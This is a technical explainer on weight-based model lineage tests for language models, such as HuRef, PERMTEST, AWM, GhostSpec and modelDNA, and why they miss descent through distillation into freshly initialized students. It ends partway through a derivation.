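# Why weight-similarity lineage methods cannot see descent through generated data

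## Two ways one model can descend from another

Model lineage is the history that connects an AI model to the earlier models its developers used to make it. Developers rarely build a model from nothing. They copy an existing model and then train it further, cut it down or blend it with others, or they train a new model on its answers. Weight-based lineage tests compare the numbers inside two models to reconstruct this history. These tests detect copies and modified copies well, but they do not detect descent when a model started from its own random numbers and was trained on another model's answers, even though it may behave much like the original.

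### Weights, initialization and base models

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, each connected to units in the next layer. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a number called a weight gives the strength of each connection, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights, or parameters, determine what the model outputs for a given input. A large language model has billions of them.

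Before training, the developer fills the network with random values, called the initialization. If two developers each draw their own random values, their models are separately initialized, whatever else the two projects have in common.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the long first stage, a developer trains the network from its initial weights to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. The pretrained model that a fine-tuned model starts from is called its base model.

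A model fine-tuned from another model's weights is still its descendant, even after long training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers often use it to get a small, cheap model with much of the ability of a large one. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, for instance, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one with 1 billion parameters.

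With soft labels, the student's target is the teacher's whole list of next-token probabilities. Write $s$ for the text so far, $a$ for a candidate next token, $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's. A common choice of loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_{a} p_T(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{p_T(a \mid s)}{p_S(a \mid s)}$$

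The loss is zero when the lists agree and grows as they diverge. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms the loss is about 0.085, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The formula doesn't include the teacher's weights, which affect the student only through the probabilities they produce.

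With hard labels, the student gets one token sampled from the teacher, say "cat", and its loss is $-\log p_S(\text{cat})$, here about 0.69. One token carries less information than the full list, but over many samples "cat" appears about seven times in ten, "dog" twice and "fox" once. Wang and colleagues note that, averaged over such samples, the hard-label loss differs from the soft-label loss above only by a term that does not depend on the student. With limited data and a small student, the two methods can still produce different models.

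Training on hard labels also requires less access to the teacher model. A company that sells access to its model may show customers the text but withhold the probabilities, which is one of the cases where Wang and colleagues recommend hard labels. Anyone who can send a model questions and save the replies can train a student on those replies without a copy of the model's weights.

A student model can learn from a teacher without training on text the teacher wrote. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes sequence-level from token-level distillation. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher commonly writes a complete answer for the student to train on. In token-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities one step at a time, sometimes along a text from the original dataset. In one experimental set-up in *Tracing Subliminal Learning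 Through Pretraining* (2026), the student writes a continuation of up to 128 tokens, both models process it, and the loss compares their probabilities along it. The student's entire training signal therefore comes from the teacher's probabilities on text the teacher didn't write.

A student model descends from a teacher through generated data if it was trained on the teacher's outputs, which may be text or probabilities, whether or not the two models share weights. A student is fresh if its developer initialized it independently of the teacher's weights.

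### Weight ancestry and descent through generated data

Two models are related by weight ancestry when one inherited its weights from the other, or when both inherited theirs from a common source. A model can inherit weights through fine-tuning, pruning (removing connections or whole layers), quantization (storing each weight less precisely), merging (combining the weights of several models) or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of the originals). The inheritance can be partial. For example, Zhu and colleagues matched the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the specific layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B from which they derive.

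Researchers who design weight tests define their target in these terms and exclude distillation. Zhu and colleagues treat only the initialization as random and count everything else, including the choice of training data, as part of the training procedure. Two separately initialized models are therefore independent under their definition, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, likewise call a student unrelated to its teacher if it was trained by distillation from freshly initialized weights, even if it mimics the teacher's outputs perfectly. "Independent" and "unrelated" are technical terms in this literature, since in the everyday sense such a student is related to the model it learned from.

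The two relations vary independently. Our reference is a chatbot A, which its developer made by fine-tuning a base model B, and we compare four other models with it.

| Model compared with A | Weight ancestry in common with A? | Descent from A through generated data? |
|---|---|---|
| A, fine-tuned further on human-written text | Yes | No |
| A fresh student of A | No | Yes |
| Base model B, fine-tuned on A's outputs | Yes, through B | Yes |
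| A model with its own initialization, trained only on human-written text | No | No |

The third row changes if the developer picks a different base. Suppose the developer starts from C, a base model that another company pretrained from its own initialization, and fine-tunes it on A's outputs. The result has C as its weight ancestor and A as its teacher. When it is compared with A, both answers are the same as for the fresh student, although it is a fine-tuned model in the ordinary sense and its publisher could truthfully name C as its base.

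Real histories also combine both relations in a single chain. If someone fine-tunes a student that was trained from scratch on A's outputs, the new model inherits the student's weights and, through them, may inherit some of A's behaviour. Comparing weights would trace the new model back to the student but not to A.

### Why auditors want lineage

Licences are the most routine reason to trace a model's parent. Even permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, require anyone who redistributes a work to keep its licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. When a model carried the proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept them. A developer who does not know a model's parent cannot check what terms came with it.

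Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model after release. If a model proves unsafe, an auditor can still find the models made from it and warn their users. Deleting the original does not remove its descendants. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, identified 33,870 source models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and found that 1,612 of them had disappeared. One deleted repository, for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references.

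Auditors also want to trace a bad trait to its source. Horwitz and colleagues propose a map of all public models, on which a known bias in one model would serve as a warning about its descendants. An investigator who starts from a faulty model could also use the map to check its ancestors. But the connections on the map are weight transformations, and Horwitz and colleagues list distillation among the relationships that charting methods cannot yet handle. An investigator could follow a flaw through fine-tunes, quantized copies and merges, but would lose track of it wherever someone had trained a student model on the flawed model's answers.

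### What model repositories record

Most of what we know about the parentage of public models comes from the people who uploaded them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports a snapshot of Hugging Face with 2,942,466 public model records. Uploaders can name a model's parent in a metadata field called base_model, according to the site's *Model Cards* documentation page. The site recognises four kinds of link to that parent: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. All four are forms of weight ancestry, and the list has no entry for a model trained on another model's outputs.

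Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face specify a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites them for the commonly repeated figure that over 60% document no parentage, but they use "over 60%" mainly for models with no documentation of any kind, a share they elsewhere put at over 50%. An earlier analysis of more than 800,000 models, in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), found that about 60% had either no model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a model) or a card with no useful information about the pretrained model behind it. Many of the more informative cards named only the root of the family, not the immediate parent.

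If fewer than 30% of models specify a parent, more than 70% specify none, so "over 60%" is true but somewhat low. The figure counts every model that declares no parent, including some that developers trained from scratch, so it overstates how many models have an undeclared parent.

Descent through generated data would have to show up in records of training data, but these are also incomplete. Jewitt and colleagues took the Hugging Face models with at least one "like", added their ancestors, and could link only 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 models (about 26%) to a named training dataset, either the model's own or an ancestor's. Erfan and colleagues examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, of which about 39% declared a dataset. A reader cannot tell from a dataset's name whether a person or a model wrote it, or which model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found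 that records also shrink from parent to child, with a parent's model card on average roughly twice as long as its child's.

Few users check any of this against the models themselves. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Both groups most often used platform metadata to verify a base model (60.0% of publishers and 40.0% of users). Only 24.0% and 14.7%, respectively, audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. Undocumented base models were an obstacle to tracing lineage for 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the samples are small and only about one in seventeen people invited responded.

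### What a negative result leaves open

Weight tests are attractive in this setting because an auditor with both sets of weights can look for shared ancestry directly, without relying on the uploader's honesty. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built a public tool for this purpose, acknowledge that it cannot detect distillation, which they call "invisible to weight forensics by construction."

Suppose two chatbots from different companies write code with the same unusual security flaw, and a weight test finds no link between them. If the test is reliable, the result is evidence against one chatbot having inherited the other's weights. But one might have trained on the other's answers, or both on a third model's answers. Both might also have picked up the flaw from the same human-written code, or the match might be a coincidence. If a fresh student and an unrelated model get the same score, the test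 cannot distinguish descent through generated data from no descent. The negative result even makes descent through generated data more probable than before, because it makes inherited weights a less likely explanation for the shared flaw.

How serious this problem is depends on whether weight-similarity tests really score students as unrelated to their teachers, and on which traits students pick up. The evidence comes from mathematical argument, controlled experiments on weights, observation of public models, experiments on which traits pass from teacher to student (some of them through data that never mention the trait), and tests that compare behaviour.

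## How weight-based lineage tests work

A weight-based lineage test computes a score for how similar two models' weights are. A threshold or statistical calculation then turns the score into a verdict on whether the models are related. The hard part is choosing what to compare, because further training changes the weights, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange them without changing what the model does.

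### The parts of a model that tests compare

Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The attention part has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. In the MLP, an up-projection matrix feeds a layer of hidden units (11,008 per block in Llama-2-7B), and a down-projection matrix turns their outputs into the MLP's output. Many models add a gate matrix, which controls how much each hidden unit passes on. Before the first block, an embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-2-7B).

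The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 9, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. This property is called permutation symmetry. If $P$ is the reordering, the swap replaces the incoming weights $W_{\text{in}}$ with $PW_{\text{in}}$ and the outgoing weights $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}$. In some networks, one can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the output. Lineage tests differ largely in how they handle such changes, which can hide a shared origin.

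### Cosine similarity of the raw weights

The simplest test writes all of a model's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and measures the angle between two such vectors:

$$\mathrm{PCS}(A,B)=\frac{\theta_A\cdot\theta_B}{\lVert\theta_A\rVert\,\lVert\theta_B\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It comes from *HuRef*, a 2024 fingerprinting method based on the observation that a model's vector barely changes direction once pretraining has converged, even after continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The vectors of models trained from separate initializations are close to perpendicular.

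modelDNA, the public tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, estimates this cosine without downloading a whole model. For each type of matrix in each layer it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape at the same places. A 4-bit quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needed 149 MB of the copy's 4.4 GB file.

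The raw cosine works only if both models store corresponding weights in the same places. Even a routine file conversion can move them. The standard converter to GGUF, a common format for quantized models, reorders rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-family models, so modelDNA has to reverse the change before comparing. Deliberate reordering does more damage. When Thakur and Khoury reordered the MLP hidden units of four public fine-tunes, the cosine with the base model fell by more than 93% in every case.

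*HuRef* therefore has a second, more robust fingerprint. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), it derives "invariant terms" from the attention and MLP weights, and permuting the units does not change these terms. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found other changes to the weights that defeat this fingerprint while preserving the model's output.

### Standard deviations across layers

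Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each attention matrix to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries. For matrix type $M$ (query, key, value or output) in layer $\ell$, they compute

$$\sigma_\ell^M=\operatorname{std}(M_\ell),\qquad S^M=[\sigma_1^M,\dots,\sigma_L^M],\qquad \rho^M=\operatorname{corr}(\hat S_A^M,\hat S_B^M)$$

where $\hat S$ is the sequence $S$ rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In Llama-2-7B, this turns 32 query matrices of almost 17 million weights each into a curve of 32 points. If two models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve by linear interpolation. A high correlation for all four matrix types counts as evidence of shared lineage.

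The curves stay similar after heavy retraining and some changes of architecture, such as the conversion of the dense model Qwen-1.8B into a mixture of experts, in which only some of the MLPs process each token. Yoon and colleagues also used the method to argue that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from a Qwen model, which Huawei denied.

Reordering a matrix's entries cannot change their standard deviation. Rotating the matrix barely changes it when the weights average about zero, because rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore seem too pessimistic when they list these curves among the signals that permutation or rotation defeats. Uneven rescaling is a more plausible attack. Multiplying one layer's query matrix by 3 and dividing its key matrix by 3 can leave the attention scores unchanged while moving a point on each curve.

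The greater weakness is that unrelated models also have similar curves. Yoon and colleagues found that most pairs in a set of twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 60 known descendants and 90 unrelated pairs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method recognised 75% of the descendants overall, but only 30% of those with extensive continued pretraining.

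Some of this resemblance may come from a shared training recipe. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared models of different sizes from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. It built a curve from the square root of each matrix's summed squared weights, and this curve separated same-series pairs from unrelated pairs better than earlier methods did. For weights that average about zero, this quantity is almost proportional to the standard deviation, so the main change is that Chen and colleagues include the MLP matrices. Models of different sizes usually have separate initializations, so a high correlation between their curves can reflect a common architecture and training procedure even if neither model inherited weights from the other.

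### Singular-value spectra

A matrix stretches space by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rotating or reordering the matrix's inputs or outputs does not affect them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, use them in a method called GhostSpec. It first multiplies attention matrices in pairs:

$$M_{qk}=W_q^{\top}W_k,\qquad M_{vo}=W_oW_v$$

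Some products of weight matrices, such as $W_oW_v$, are unaffected by a class of changes that could disguise a model's lineage. For example, replacing $W_v$ with $CW_v$ and $W_o$ with $W_oC^{-1}$, for a suitable invertible matrix $C$, leaves the model's outputs the same. The product also stays the same, because $W_oC^{-1}CW_v=W_oW_v$.

GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values of each product, since earlier research suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the small ones. It scales them from 0 to 1 and computes the mean squared difference between each layer of one model and each layer of the other. An alignment algorithm then pairs the layers in order, with a penalty for skipping any, so the method can compare a model with a version that has lost or gained layers. The similarity score is the average difference along the best alignment.

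Wang, Ma and colleagues compared GhostSpec with the raw cosine on modified versions of Llama-2-7B:

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Raw cosine (PCS) | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, a fine-tune | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma, after long continued pretraining | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Llama-2-7B with rescaled weights | 0.597 | 0.976 |
| Llama-2-7B with permuted weights | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B, pruned to a smaller shape | 0.000 | 0.889 |
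| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.503 |

GhostSpec's maximum score in this setting is 0.976, which the formula gives when the spectra are identical. The unrelated OPT model scores 0.503 because GhostSpec discards the directions and keeps only the amounts of stretching, and two matrices can have similar spectra without a common origin. Wang, Ma and colleagues also tried to fine-tune a small Llama model so that its spectrum moved away from the original's, but found this difficult to do without damaging the model's performance.

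### Matching hidden units and computing a p-value

Whether a score such as 0.5 is high on any of these measures depends on what unrelated models score. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the null hypothesis (the assumption a test tries to reject) that the two models come from independent random initializations. Their test produces a p-value, the probability of at least as much similarity if the null hypothesis is true.

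Their procedure, PERMTEST, makes $T$ copies of the first model and shuffles the hidden units of each copy at random. It then computes a similarity measure $\phi$ between the second model and the original, and between the second model and every copy. Ignoring ties, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{t:\phi(\pi_t(\theta_1),\theta_2)>\phi(\theta_1,\theta_2)\}}{T+1}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the shuffle for copy $t$ and $\#$ counts the copies that beat the original. With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

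The p-value is exact because of permutation symmetry. Standard initialization and the usual training algorithms treat all hidden units alike. Shuffling the units before training would have produced the same trained model with its units shuffled, so each shuffled copy was exactly as likely to arise as the original. If the second model is independent of the first, the original is therefore no more likely than any copy to rank highest. If the original does outrank its copies, that is evidence that the second model contains some trace of the first model's ordering of units. This holds however the second model was trained and whatever data either model was trained on.

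A faster version replaces the shuffled copies with a formula. For each block, a step called MATCH takes the up-projection matrices, in which each row holds one hidden unit's incoming weights. It computes the cosine between every row of one model and every row of the other, then pairs the units one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. (Finding such a pairing is known as the assignment problem.) In a fine-tune, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on. The SPEARMAN step measures how close the matching $\pi$ comes to this pattern, with $h$ hidden units:

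$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If each of five units matches its own counterpart, $r=1$. If units 1 to 5 match units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and $r=0.3$. A correlation of 0.3 could easily arise by chance with five units, but would be practically impossible by chance with 11,008. Comparing $r\sqrt{(h-2)/(1-r^2)}$ with a t-distribution gives a p-value for the block. Fisher's method then combines the p-values from the $L$ blocks by comparing $-2\sum_\ell\log p_\ell$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom.

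Zhu and colleagues ran this on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The combined p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs. For Llama-2-7B and its descendants, they fell below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, the limit of the computer's number format. The up-projection test gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.60 against four independently trained models.

This test is easy to fool. Anyone can fine-tune a model and then shuffle its hidden units, after which the best matching is no longer the identity. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for models with a gate matrix. For input $x$, gate matrix $G$, up-projection $U$ and down-projection $D$, such an MLP computes

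$$f(x)=D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot(Ux)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists unit by unit. Because each unit's gate value multiplies that same unit's up-projection value, someone who moves a unit has to move both. The test runs text through the two models and matches their units twice, once by gate values and once by up-projection values. It then uses SPEARMAN to compare the two matchings with each other. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both matchings recover the same shuffle. If the models are independent, the matchings disagree.

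The second test works on models of different widths and can compare single blocks. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to their sources in Llama 3.1-8B. They have no proof that its output is a true p-value, though it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs. For a model without a gate matrix, they train a small gated MLP to imitate the original MLP and test that instead.

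In a robustness check that bears directly on distillation, they took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced one MLP at a time with a randomly initialized MLP of twice the width, trained to reproduce the old one's outputs. The test still linked the replacement to Llama 2 in all 32 blocks, so a new component can acquire a recognisable internal structure from outputs alone. But the conditions were much more favourable than in ordinary distillation. The new MLP learned from the exact internal signals of a single layer, and the rest of the network kept its inherited weights. A student model trained on a chatbot's replies has neither advantage.

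### Undoing the disguise with AWM

AWM, presented by Zeng and colleagues at ICLR 2026, is designed to reverse a rearrangement of the weights before comparing two models. It starts from the embedding matrix, where each row belongs to a known token. An adversary can hardly hide which row is which, but can reorder the columns or flip their signs by changing the later layers to match. AWM takes the tokens that both models share, computes the cosine between every pair of columns across the two models, and solves the assignment problem to recover the reordering and the sign flips.

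It then applies the same correction to the query and key matrices. An adversary may still have rotated these, so AWM compares them with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. For two matrices $X$ and $Y$ whose columns have mean zero, the basic linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

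where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, CKA checks whether the rows that resemble each other in $X$ also do so in $Y$. AWM uses a variant that corrects for a bias in small samples, and averages its absolute value over the query and key matrices of all layers.

On AWM's scale from 0 to 100, none of the 90 unrelated pairs scored above 1.5, while the listed fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B scored at least 96.8. AWM separated all 60 descendants from the unrelated pairs, including Qwen2.5-Coder, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. Qwen2.5-Coder's AWM score was 135 standard deviations from the unrelated average, but its *HuRef* score was only 0.57 standard deviations away. The hardest case was a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, pruned from one with 8 billion, which scored 12 standard deviations from the unrelated average. AWM depends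 on the embeddings, so a developer who retrained them from scratch with a new vocabulary would undermine its first step.

Chen and colleagues criticise AWM for scoring same-series models of different sizes as low as unrelated models. This is a limitation when identifying who made a model, but a low score for two separately initialized models is correct when testing whether one inherited the other's weights.

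### Centred residual signatures

In a transformer, each block adds a correction to the signal it receives and passes the sum on. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrices that produce the correction. For a simple MLP, the product is $M_\ell=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Shuffling the hidden units leaves this product unchanged, because $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}PW_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ for any permutation matrix $P$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a nonzero factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor also leaves it unchanged.

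The product can't serve as a fingerprint as it stands. Training gives it a strong component along the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and this happens in independently trained models too. A test based only on the strength of that component did slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.417, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

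$$R_\ell=M_\ell-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M_\ell)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(M_\ell)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the number of rows. Consider two small matrices from unrelated models:

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices have a cosine similarity of about 0.64. Both have a trace of 4, so the formula subtracts 2 from each diagonal entry. The cosine similarity of the remainders is 0, so the original similarity came entirely from the shared identity component. The effect is smaller in real models. On a set of small GPT-2 models, centring cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

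To score a pair of models, the method scales each remainder to length 1, matches the blocks by solving an assignment problem, and averages the cosines of the matched blocks. Llama-2-7B scored 0.995 against its official chat version and 0.336 against CodeLlama, which was trained much further. The threshold is the highest score that the reference model gets against a set of independently trained models. With $n$ such models, the implied p-value can be no smaller than $1/(n+1)$. The Llama 2 comparison used seven, so its p-value can be no smaller than 0.125, which is much weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues can get from a single pair.

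The method compares only models with the same depth and width. Rotating the signal that runs between blocks would defeat it, but with the learned scaling in standard normalization layers, the rotation would change the model's outputs. A model owner can also remove the signature through training. In one experiment on small MLPs, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and lowering it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

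### From scores to verdicts and family trees

modelDNA combines several of these signals: layer-wise standard deviations, sampled cosines, singular values, and the small vectors of biases and normalization weights. A logistic model turns them into a probability of shared lineage. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 unresolved. If it cannot compute a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated pairs.

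A lineage test can return "no match" for a real descendant because of a simple limitation in the tool. SOLAR-10.7B is a known descendant of a 32-layer model, which its developers expanded to 48 layers. modelDNA does not yet search for an alignment between models of different depth, so it returned "no match" with a note that the layer counts differed.

modelDNA can also estimate the proportions in which a merged model combines its parents. Most merging methods approximately take a weighted average of the parents' weights, so a sample of the merged weights is approximately the same average of the parents' samples. modelDNA solves for the proportions by least squares, constrained to add up to one. For Monarch-7B, whose creator published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

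Most pairwise scores are symmetric, so they don't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues note that their test doesn't distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent. Suppose someone fine-tunes A into B, and then B into C. Thakur and Khoury found that similarity falls as models get further apart in the family tree, so the scores should place B between A and C. They would look the same if C had been fine-tuned into B, and B into A.

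Two projects by Horwitz and colleagues, MoTHer (the method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*) and the later Model Atlas, start from weight distances across a whole repository of models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, both projects add assumptions about the structure of model families to recover directed trees. Both list distillation and undocumented merges as unsolved.

### How the methods treat distillation

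All of these methods look for something a model keeps from an earlier set of weights, whether the direction of a vector, the order of the hidden units or the remainder of a matrix product. Their designers also define the task this way. Under the definitions of Zhu and colleagues and of Thakur and Khoury, a low score for a fresh student is correct. Zeng and colleagues ask whether a model was "trained from scratch or derived from an existing base model", and a fresh student counts as trained from scratch.

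Yoon and colleagues are less clear about whether their method covers distillation. They list it among the techniques that defeat earlier fingerprints and say their work aims to meet this challenge, but they define derivation as continued training, fine-tuning or other modification of a model. They validated the method on known lineages consisting of fine-tunes and a conversion to a mixture of experts, which can't show whether it would detect a student model trained from scratch.

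A model with "distill" in its name may still have inherited weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Distill-Qwen, alongside pruned and quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B, as a relative that its fingerprint should match. That makes sense if Distill-Qwen started from Qwen's weights. A match would then identify the source of its weights but provide no information about its teacher.

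Bin Adil and Aamir apply their conclusion about distillation to every weight-space method, arguing that a distilled student "shares no weight linkage with its teacher". That is true of students trained from a fresh initialization, but not of students that start from the teacher's own base model. They reasoned from how the methods work and did not test the claim on students. The exact p-values are calculated on the assumption that the two models are statistically independent, but a student's training data depend on the teacher's weights. The p-values' guarantee therefore covers a fresh student only if the teacher's outputs carry no information about the order of the teacher's hidden units.

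## Why a student with its own starting weights matches its teacher only by chance

Two long lists of independent random numbers almost never resemble each other. A fine-tune is therefore easy to recognise, because its weights resemble its parent's far more closely than chance would explain. For the same reason, a student with its own random starting weights almost never resembles its teacher before training. The question is whether training, which makes the student behave like the teacher, also makes its weights more like the teacher's.

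### The angle between random vectors

Let $u$ be any vector of length 1, and let the $n$ entries of $v$ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Their dot product has mean 0 and variance $s^2(u_1^2+\dots+u_n^2)=s^2$. When $n$ is large, the length of $v$ is close to $s\sqrt n$. Dividing the dot product by this length gives the cosine, which has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about

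$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

With 100 entries, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.1. With half a million, roughly the number that Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA samples from each matrix, it is 0.0014, so a cosine of 0.01 would be seven standard deviations from zero.

Only $v$ has to be random in this calculation, so the other vector can be the weights of a fully trained teacher, provided the student's developer drew $v$ independently of them. A newly initialized student's cosine similarity with its teacher is therefore almost certainly within a few thousandths of zero.

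Now suppose someone fine-tunes the teacher and moves its weights by 5% of their length in an unrelated direction. In a space with so many dimensions, an unrelated direction is almost perpendicular to the original vector. By Pythagoras, the new vector is $\sqrt{1+0.05^2}\approx1.00125$ times as long as the old one, and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.05^2}}\approx0.9988$$

This is about 700 standard deviations above zero. Much larger movements are also easy to detect. A perpendicular movement as long as the original weights would give a cosine of 0.71, and one ten times as long would still give about 0.1. The raw cosine of 0.505 between Llama 2 and Llemma corresponds to a perpendicular movement of about 1.7 times the original length.

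A fine-tune starts at a cosine of 1 with its parent and loses similarity slowly, whereas a fresh student starts near 0 with its teacher. The student gains similarity only if training moves it towards the teacher's particular weights; moving a long way in an unrelated direction doesn't raise the cosine. But distillation pushes the student towards the teacher's behaviour, so we can't tell from the geometry of random vectors alone whether its weights will also move towards the teacher's.

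### The guarantee for independent models

Zhu and colleagues proved a result that also holds for trained weights. It concerns PERMTEST, their permutation test, which ranks the similarity of two models against the similarity of shuffled copies. Write $\theta_1^0$ for the first model's initial weights, $A$ for its training procedure, $\theta_1=A(\theta_1^0)$ for its trained weights and $\pi$ for a reordering of its hidden units. Their Theorem 1 assumes that

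- $\pi\theta_1^0$ has the same probability distribution as $\theta_1^0$, so that no order of the units is more likely than another at initialization;
- $A(\pi\theta_1^0)=\pi A(\theta_1^0)$, so that training a reordered initialization produces the same trained model with its units reordered;
- the second model's weights, $\theta_2$, are statistically independent of $\theta_1$.

If the test uses $T$ shuffled copies and breaks ties at random, the p-value for an independent pair is equally likely to be any of $1/(T+1),\,2/(T+1),\dots,1$. With 99 copies, exactly 5% of independent pairs get a p-value of 0.05 or less. This is true for any similarity measure.

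The usual training algorithms satisfy the second assumption, but a procedure that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate it. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, also violates it once the choice of units is fixed. Zhu and colleagues therefore proved a second version for training procedures that satisfy the assumption only in distribution.

They also checked that shared training data does not produce a match. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture (OLMo) on the same dataset, but initialized them separately and ordered the data differently. At four checkpoints between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, the tests that match hidden units by their weights or activations gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, too high to indicate common ancestry.

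### A student's data depend on its teacher's weights

Theorem 1 does not apply as stated to distillation, because it requires the two models' weights to be statistically independent, and the student's training data depend on the teacher's weights. If a teacher's initialization happens to make it write unusually long answers, for example, its student will learn to write long answers too, and the student's weights will reflect this.

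The p-value is still uniform. The following derivation, which is not from a published paper, adapts Zhu and colleagues' proof by replacing independence with a weaker condition.

Suppose a teacher has only two hidden units, and training gives one of them role $a$ and the other role $b$. Their order, $(a,b)$ or $(b,a)$, depends on the initialization, and each is equally likely. The teacher's outputs are the same in either case, so they contain no information about the order. A student trained on them may develop its own versions of $a$ and $b$, but their order depends on the student's initialization, so it matches the teacher's with probability 1/2. With three units, the probability is 1/6. With the 11,008 units in one block of Llama-2-7B, it is 1 divided by a number with almost 40,000 digits.

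For the general case, let $\theta_T$ be the teacher's trained weights. Let $R$ stand for everything else that affects the student, including the prompts, the random choices in sampling the teacher's answers, the student's initialization and the order of its training data. The student's trained weights are then some function of the two:

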